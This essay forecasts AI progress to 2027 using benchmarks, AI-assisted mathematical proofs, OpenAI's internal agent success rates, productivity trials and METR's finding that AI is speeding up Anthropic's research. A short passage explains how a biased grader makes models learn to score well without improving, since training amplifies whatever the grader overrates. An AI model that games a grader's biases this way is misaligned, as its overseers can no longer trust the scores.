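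Agents may also do better on some checkable tasks because they have trained on similar ones. METR has suggested that agents do better on a benchmark called MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks because MirrorCode gives them a precise specification, because companies already train them on similar tasks, or both. Agents also don't always do better on checkable tasks at work. At OpenAI, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, although code is the standard example of checkable work.

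### Slow and disputed feedback

The speed of checking matters because training needs many rounds, each with many attempts to mark. A single round might have 1,000 problems and 64 attempts at each, or 64,000 attempts in total. If a set of software tests takes ten seconds to run, marking them all takes 178 hours of computing, which 200 machines can finish in under an hour. If an expert needs half an hour per attempt, marking them takes 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

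Even then, the expert may have only an opinion. To find out whether a research direction is good, someone has to pursue it, which can take months. Comparing 64 proposed directions would mean running 64 projects. Each project would also produce only one result for a long series of decisions, with little indication of which decisions affected it.

Disagreement among experts adds noise to the grades. Suppose half the attempts are good and graders classify each one correctly 70% of the time. Good attempts then score 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.3. The model learns from this difference, which is 0.4 instead of the 1 that perfect grading would give, so it needs roughly six times as many attempts (1/0.4²) to get an equally clear signal. A rich company could pay for the extra attempts, but more grading would only reinforce a bias that all its graders share. If experts tend to overrate confident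 and polished proposals, the model will learn to write that way, whether or not its ideas get better.

Some tasks have an exact score but still depend on good ideas and expensive experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and by March 2026 they had cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the 78th record. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR estimated, very roughly, that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 of human labour, most of it spent on ideas that don't work.

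The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. So an exact score doesn't guarantee good ideas. However, these models are at least two generations old as of late 2026, and the comparison was hard because people had already found the easiest improvements.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic checking because a program can check a proof written in Lean step by step. In December 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported a claim that GPT-5 had solved one open problem on its own, though the result had not yet been peer reviewed. Eleven months later, Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September.

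On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The most striking result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of these points all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

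Many of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime. A specialist's reaction carries some weight, but it doesn't verify the proof. In late November mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to go through, so the number of confirmed theorems could be lower than the number of manuscripts.

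The outside evidence is much better for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November as a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Oxford's James Maynard thought the proof 98 to 99% likely to be correct before anyone had verified it. But he cautioned that someone had to establish that the code proved the intended hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the rules of logic, but not that it is the theorem people meant to prove.

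The next day the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describe what the checkers did:

- They compiled all 175,187 files.
- They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.
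- They confirmed that the proof made no extra unproven assumptions.
- They ran the exported proof through separate proof-checking programs.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could now be wrong only if all the checking programs had undetected bugs.

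According to IBTimes Australia, the certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says he and Claude have also formally proved a generalised version for a wider family of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A forecast that depended on the prize being awarded could therefore fail at the end of 2027 even though the proof is correct.

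Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed how much of the work Claude did. The main evidence is Alpöge's account, which describes about six weeks of collaboration with an internal version of the model. He chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and find the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then came up with steps that surprised him, such as repeating a construction √X times when studying a sum of length X, according to the letter reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

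If this account is accurate, the model produced important new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it can only do routine work. But a person chose the problem and suggested the approach, and a program was available to reject mistakes. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would have found the approach itself.

Understanding the proof is a separate task. Maynard said no human fully understands it. Brian Conrad, who supervised the author of an unfinished rival proof, criticised Alpöge for releasing something he did not fully understand. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A program can check that the shorter proof is valid, but mathematicians will have to judge whether it explains anything.

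### Tests of judgement

METR's November update included two judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing one is a good test of judgement because an evaluation has to measure something important, be difficult but possible, and leave no loopholes. People often get this wrong too, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed.

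METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps the bar is for a competent design, which METR still might not think worth running. If so, AI may already be able to design acceptable evaluations, but not ones that researchers want to use.

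In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Such arguments have no answer key, so the result depends on whose judgement serves as the standard. The result is also relevant to a popular proposal to train AI judgement by having models grade other models' work.

An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), tested judgement in a complete research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the work was unpublished, the agents couldn't recall the answers from papers in their training data. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

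The agents failed where expected, since they could do the technical work but still did not produce research that experts accepted. But the study covered only two projects, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Companies have also released much stronger models since July. The study is best read as a baseline, and repeating it with the models of late 2027 would be one of the more informative tests available.

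Progress in fiction is also hard to judge. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. She found that they still wrote poorly, though better than when asked to write a scene. She thought GPT-6 Astra was clearly the best at the writing itself, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. Mowshowitz quotes both, and nobody has a set of tests that could settle the disagreement.

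### Will the skill carry over?

Some people expect training on mathematics and code to improve judgement as well. A model that learns to break a problem into parts, notice contradictions and abandon a failing approach could use the same habits to plan a study. On this view, judgement tasks lag behind checkable ones but improve for much the same reasons. The rise in METR's ratings for evaluation design fits this view, as does Piper's experience with Gemini Neon and its smaller counterpart, Carbon. She found them unbeatable at running an experiment and picking out the useful parts of the results, and they suggested further questions she hadn't thought of.

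The proposal to use models as graders doesn't need the skill to carry over by itself. A grading model scores each attempt at a judgement task, and training proceeds as if that score came from an automatic checker. This removes the 16 years of expert marking, and the grader doesn't have to be very good. Suppose its score s is the true quality of an attempt plus an independent random error, with both measured from their averages and both following a bell curve. The expected quality q of an attempt with score s is

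$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, only half of a high score reflects quality. Even so, choosing the top-scoring attempt out of 100 gives about 71% of the improvement that a perfect grader would give.

This is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but only if the errors are random. Training makes whatever scores well more common, so if the grader consistently overrates something, the model will produce more of it and scores will rise faster than quality. METR's philosophy task suggests that models are still worse graders than people, though they could still be good enough to help.

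Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes a narrower claim about how far progress carries over to other tasks. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. His argument requires only that enough of AI research be testable, not that AI acquire taste in philosophy or fiction. The NanoGPT results count somewhat against his claim, because the gains were small even though the score was exact, but they come from older models.

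Sceptics expect the gap to last. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus argued that much of the recent advance probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and verification to the models. Those tools have no obvious equivalent in most office work, so he would expect much smaller gains there. This explanation seems incomplete for the Riemann proof, because a checker can't supply the ideas it tests. Naam adds that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because researchers need to score them mechanically. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up but, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), cautions that the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

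The two views predict different results on tests that researchers could repeat in 2027:

| Task | If skill carries over | If the gap lasts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff adopt some designs | Designs stay near the bar and go unused | Borderline above the bar, none useful |
| Grading philosophical arguments | Models match human graders | Models remain behind while their mathematics improves | Models behind |
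| Unpublished research questions | Original authors accept most results | Authors still reject most of them | Authors rejected both |

Another major mathematical proof would do little to show which side is right, because both sides expect more of them. *Understanding AI* describes a possible world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, and the Riemann proof is consistent with that world.

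So far the evidence favours slow carry-over from checkable tasks to tasks that need judgement, more than either a permanent gap or rapid convergence. Models have improved at designing evaluations, but the evidence for this is two verbal ratings a year apart, which is too little to extrapolate from. By the end of 2027, METR's staff will more likely than not have found at least one AI-designed evaluation useful, since that takes only one success among many attempts. Models are much less likely to be designing evaluations consistently as well as METR's own researchers do. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the argument may continue past 2027.

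## How AI performs in real work

Most jobs mix checkable tasks with ones that need judgement, and the instructions are rarely as clear as a benchmark's. The most detailed evidence on how AI handles such work comes from OpenAI, which publishes success rates for the work its own researchers give to coding agents. Those rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. If they reflect what AI can really do, the capabilities that forecasters expect by the end of 2027 based on benchmarks could arrive more than a year later.

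### OpenAI's task records

In the method OpenAI described in September 2026, an AI agent reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents and classifies whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and plots a success rate only if at least 50 sessions and 50 users contributed to it. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so some of these details may have changed.

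Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of AI research. In the September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on the work people still do themselves. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

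The November report gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents can be useful even when they don't complete a task alone. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

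The rates also vary a great deal by activity. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Activity | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

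Success rates varied by a similar amount across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Part of the spread may arise because some activities require more decisions per hour than others. Someone who monitors a training run for three hours spends much of that time waiting in case something goes wrong, while someone who writes code for three hours makes hundreds of decisions, any of which could spoil the result. An agent that can handle the first task may be far from able to handle the second, even though both take a person three hours.

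### Better agents or easier requests

OpenAI warns that some of the rise in the success rate since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate to agents. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, and succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write code for running models. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of all requests, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

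There are signs of such a shift. OpenAI found that the use of agents rose notably between January and August for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two activities with the highest success rates in the November data. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. People tend to give a more capable assistant harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

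A change in the mix of requests is unlikely to explain the whole rise. In the two-activity example, monitoring's share of requests would have to grow by 43 percentage points to lift the success rate by 23 points. That is a lot for seven months, especially among tasks of similar estimated length. A shift a quarter as large would add about six points, so the agents probably improved substantially, though by less than the headline figures. OpenAI could check this by giving its current agents a sample of the requests from March.

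### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Google published a chart much like OpenAI's, though for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons that the companies' models should have on METR's scale, given their ECI scores. Those benchmark estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

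Closing this 33-fold gap would take 18 months even at one doubling every 3.6 months. If success at work improved at that pace from October 2026, OpenAI's agents would reach the benchmark estimate for today's models in April 2028. Naam thinks they are improving much more slowly.

The curve METR fits to its own results shows roughly how a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can correspond to an 80% horizon of minutes. The table below shows the result of fitting the same type of curve to OpenAI's two rates for each month, assuming every task in a group took about 2.8 hours or 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale).

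| OpenAI's rates from | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's partly by coincidence. He adjusted his upward to allow for requests that no agent could have completed, while this calculation uses OpenAI's rates as published. The calculation also extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, so small changes in the success rates have a large effect on the result. If the October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and at 48% it would be 26 minutes. Success rates for shorter tasks would give a much more reliable estimate.

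The table also suggests why people disagree about the speed of progress when they look at the same records. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's claim that OpenAI's agents fell further behind the forecasts between June and October is about the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is the better measure for someone who wants to rely on an agent, but small errors also distort it the most.

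### How much of the gap is real?

Naam's benchmark figure of nine hours is an estimate based on his rule of thumb for ECI scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was eleven times the 80% horizon. Applying that ratio to METR's reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours gives an 80% horizon of under four hours, which is about 14 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, rather than the 33 times implied by Naam's figure. The ratio may have changed since Opus 4.5, so this figure is uncertain too.

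OpenAI and METR may also measure human time differently. Kwa and colleagues based METR's task times on people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. OpenAI's researchers already know their own code, so if the estimates assume someone like them, an hour in OpenAI's records represents more work than an hour on METR's scale. With the tenfold difference that Naam considers possible, the gaps of 33 and 14 shrink to about 3 and 1.4. With a threefold difference, they shrink to about 11 and 5.

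This would explain the gap, but the gap would still matter to an employer. A company normally gives a task to someone who knows its systems, so an agent that takes on the task has to match that person, not a capable newcomer. Naam credits *AI 2027* with saying in advance that times on benchmarks and in real work might differ significantly.

METR tries to give agents clear tasks that are possible to complete, but a busy researcher may leave out an important detail or ask for something that can't be done. Agents also fail when the tools they depend on break. If a tenth of OpenAI's October requests were impossible for such reasons, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes on the curve above, or about 44 minutes if a fifth were impossible. Naam also adjusted for these problems and concluded that they make little difference overall. This seems right, since even 44 minutes is about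 a twelfth of nine hours.

Coping with unclear requests is part of most jobs. A good employee who receives a vague instruction asks a question or works out what the manager probably meant. When forecasting how agents will do at work, it makes sense to discount their failures on unclear requests only if a person would have failed too.

OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes could instead make its published success rates too high, if those cases failed more often than the rest. They may have, because researchers are likely to use an agent's clearly good work and leave evidence of success, while work they quietly abandon may leave no clear outcome.

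These points suggest that agents' time horizons are shorter at work than on benchmarks, but by a factor nearer five than thirty. The factor of five comes from dividing the 14-fold gap by three to allow for familiarity. At METR's current rate of progress, it means that performance at work lags benchmarks by about eight months. The lag could be as short as two months if specialists are ten times faster, or as long as eighteen if Naam's comparison needs no adjustment. The horizon that the METR trend gives for spring 2027 is therefore a rough forecast of agents' horizon at work by the end of that year.

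### Google's result

The nine minutes at Google may partly reflect a weaker model. Before the launch, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cited people with direct access to the project who said that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it, and struggled with certain coding tasks. Google said it would be inaccurate to say the model underperformed in coding. One employee familiar with its development denied that it had trouble with messy, real-world code.

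In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz considered the released model a substantial advance for Google but saw no reason to use it over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one user's preference, but it fits the view of some Google employees that their company was behind.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research while people remain involved. The two companies' researchers do different work and may classify success differently, so the gap between nine and 16 minutes is weak evidence of which company's agents are better. The comparison with benchmarks is more useful, since both records give an 80% horizon of minutes while the benchmarks imply hours.

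### Why people use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

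This is reasonable if failures are cheap. Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. If the researcher spends c hours on instructions and checking, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves time on average if instructing the agent and checking its work take less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time the researcher would need to do the task alone. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, that limit is about 83 minutes. If instructions and checking take 20 minutes, the expected time falls from three hours to just under two, including the time to do the task by hand if the agent fails. If they take 90 minutes, delegating wastes time, even though the agent is just as capable.

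An agent's value therefore depends largely on how long its work takes to check. A person can quickly see whether a broken training run has restarted, but will find it hard to tell whether an analysis contains a subtle mistake. TechRadar notes that work from OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction. According to Infobae, some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must review closely before trying it at a larger scale.

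Help with technical problems is one area where agents seem to have replaced human effort. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people also posted in a main internal technical support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that grew to make up for this. These declines are better evidence than heavy use alone, because researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had been poor.

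### Trials with software developers

Measuring how much time AI saves, rather than how much people use or like it, requires comparing similar work done with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to do this. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

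The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. They were wrong about the direction of the effect even though they had just done the work. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's polls of its staff, though those researchers have much better agents and far more practice with them.

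The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI performs at the end of 2026. METR started a larger trial in the second half of 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

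METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part at all. This problem gets worse as AI improves, and a similar trial in 2027 could miss most of the gain unless it pays developers enough to work without AI.

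Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how much AI helps a particular group of people, not what AI can do alone. An agent might be able to complete a task that its user never thinks to delegate, or it might slow down an expert who could do the work faster than explain it. A small speedup is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of AI capability, but strong evidence against a forecast of developers' output.

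### From more code to more software

Time saved on coding doesn't turn directly into finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. The total time falls to

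$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, so the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more, because deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to release it would take as long as before. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and more activity is not quite the same thing as faster coding, but the calculation shows why a large gain in one part of a job can disappear in the total. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and increasingly limit progress.

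Downloads could also lag because people have limited attention for new software, and because much of the additional code may serve only the person who asked for it, a benefit that download counts would not capture. Download counts are therefore a better guide to what AI has done for software users in general than to how capable the agents are. They would probably lag even if the agents of 2027 could write any program on request.

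Better agents will eventually take over some of the other work too. But firms have to change how they review code, who may approve a release and what they do when an agent makes a costly mistake. Thirteen months is a short time for that, so forecasts for the end of 2027 should assume much less change in economic output than in capability.

### Professional tasks outside software

Two tests cover a wider range of paid work, and their first results were very different. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built GDPval from tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.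 By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and game development, which took the original freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on six projects (2.5%).

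Results on these two tests of professional work, both from the same autumn, differ nineteenfold, and much of the difference comes from the tests' design. GDPval's tasks take people about seven hours on average and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects take about four times as long and often require video, three-dimensional models or several files that have to fit together. GDPval also provides the necessary background in the prompt and requires only a single piece of work, so it doesn't test whether a system would find out what a client wants or revise a draft after a complaint.

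The launch scores are more than a year old, and the best systems have improved greatly since. A score of 2.5% in October 2025 is no better evidence of a lasting limit than the 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 was that July. On GDPval, a score of 83% leaves little room to measure further progress. It also doesn't mean that AI can do 83% of anyone's job, because a job consists of many connected tasks and a serious error in one can outweigh the savings from the others.

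OpenAI's October success rates of 35 to 46% are probably a better starting point than GDPval's 83% for the first section's office-work forecast. The two-to-eight-hour assignments in that forecast resemble GDPval's in length and file types, which favours the AI. But the evaluator takes them from firms' own records, including any ambiguities in the original briefs, and the results must be usable as they stand. OpenAI's tasks were the same length and were done under similar conditions, though they involved research rather than office work.

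## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The calculations so far assume that progress continues at its recent pace. It could speed up during 2027, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and better models may make the next ones arrive sooner. If progress ran at 1.3 times the recent pace for thirteen months, the 12-week horizon projected for the end of 2027 would become 26 weeks. At twice the pace, it would become about 150 weeks, or three working years.

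The best evidence, from METR's inspection of Anthropic in autumn 2026, suggests that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress, perhaps by a lot. It is much harder to tell whether the speedup will grow in 2027, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI's role in its own development as a loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model then helps them find the next improvement sooner. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but the loop can speed up progress long before then.

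Cunningham and colleagues explain why a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and research needs more than intelligence. As with software releases, speeding up one step leaves the others to limit the total, so agents that write experiments instantly still need chips to run them. Good training data could also run short. And someone has to choose which experiments are worth running, and agents have so far been worst at that kind of judgement.

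### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. METR's list of what they saw, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, staff numbers, the amount of code written, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI did on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it depended heavily on what the company chose to provide.

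The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, according to the assessment as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

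That interval makes the result look more precise than it is, because the figure also depends on which models and which method the analyst chooses:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
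| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Every analysis gives a faster pace than before, but the lowest is barely above no change.

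METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

For now, AI speeds up its own development mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR the same, though METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI will soon matter more.

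METR's most relevant finding for 2027 is that it saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. The list also leaves out human judgement, which may well be the input that AI is slowest to replace.

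### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

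This is a reasonable defence, but it severely limits what outsiders can check. They can test the 1.9 figure to some extent by scoring Anthropic's models as they come out, but they can't test the 80% share or the lack of bottlenecks this way, and those claims determine whether the trend will get steeper. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR writes that much of the evidence has several plausible readings, and that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who have seen the evidence, are very unsure how to combine them. METR concludes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

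There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

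McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its own speed. The report would be most useful if it explained how the company separates the effect of AI from the effects of more staff, chips and data.

### AI Futures Project's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to revise their forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would choose an all-AI research team over the world's best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

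They start from the 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI, and stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Labour is only one input to research. If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, growing with the square root of each, labour would have to become about 2.9 times as productive (1.7²) to produce the same speedup.

They then estimate the date in six ways:

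| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress towards choosing experiments as well as a SAR would, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their output, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
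| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Time to superintelligence if better software alone can drive a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further boost from automation. That rate is already well above the historical one, which is enough to bring the date into 2027. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the method's parameters.

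The ECI method's date depends on how quickly AI became useful to researchers. If staff reports of past gains are accurate, part of the speedup is more than a year old and the extrapolation gives December. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, its effect has grown faster and the date is July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in around a year, with a SAR before then, but only if software progress can sustain itself without more chips.

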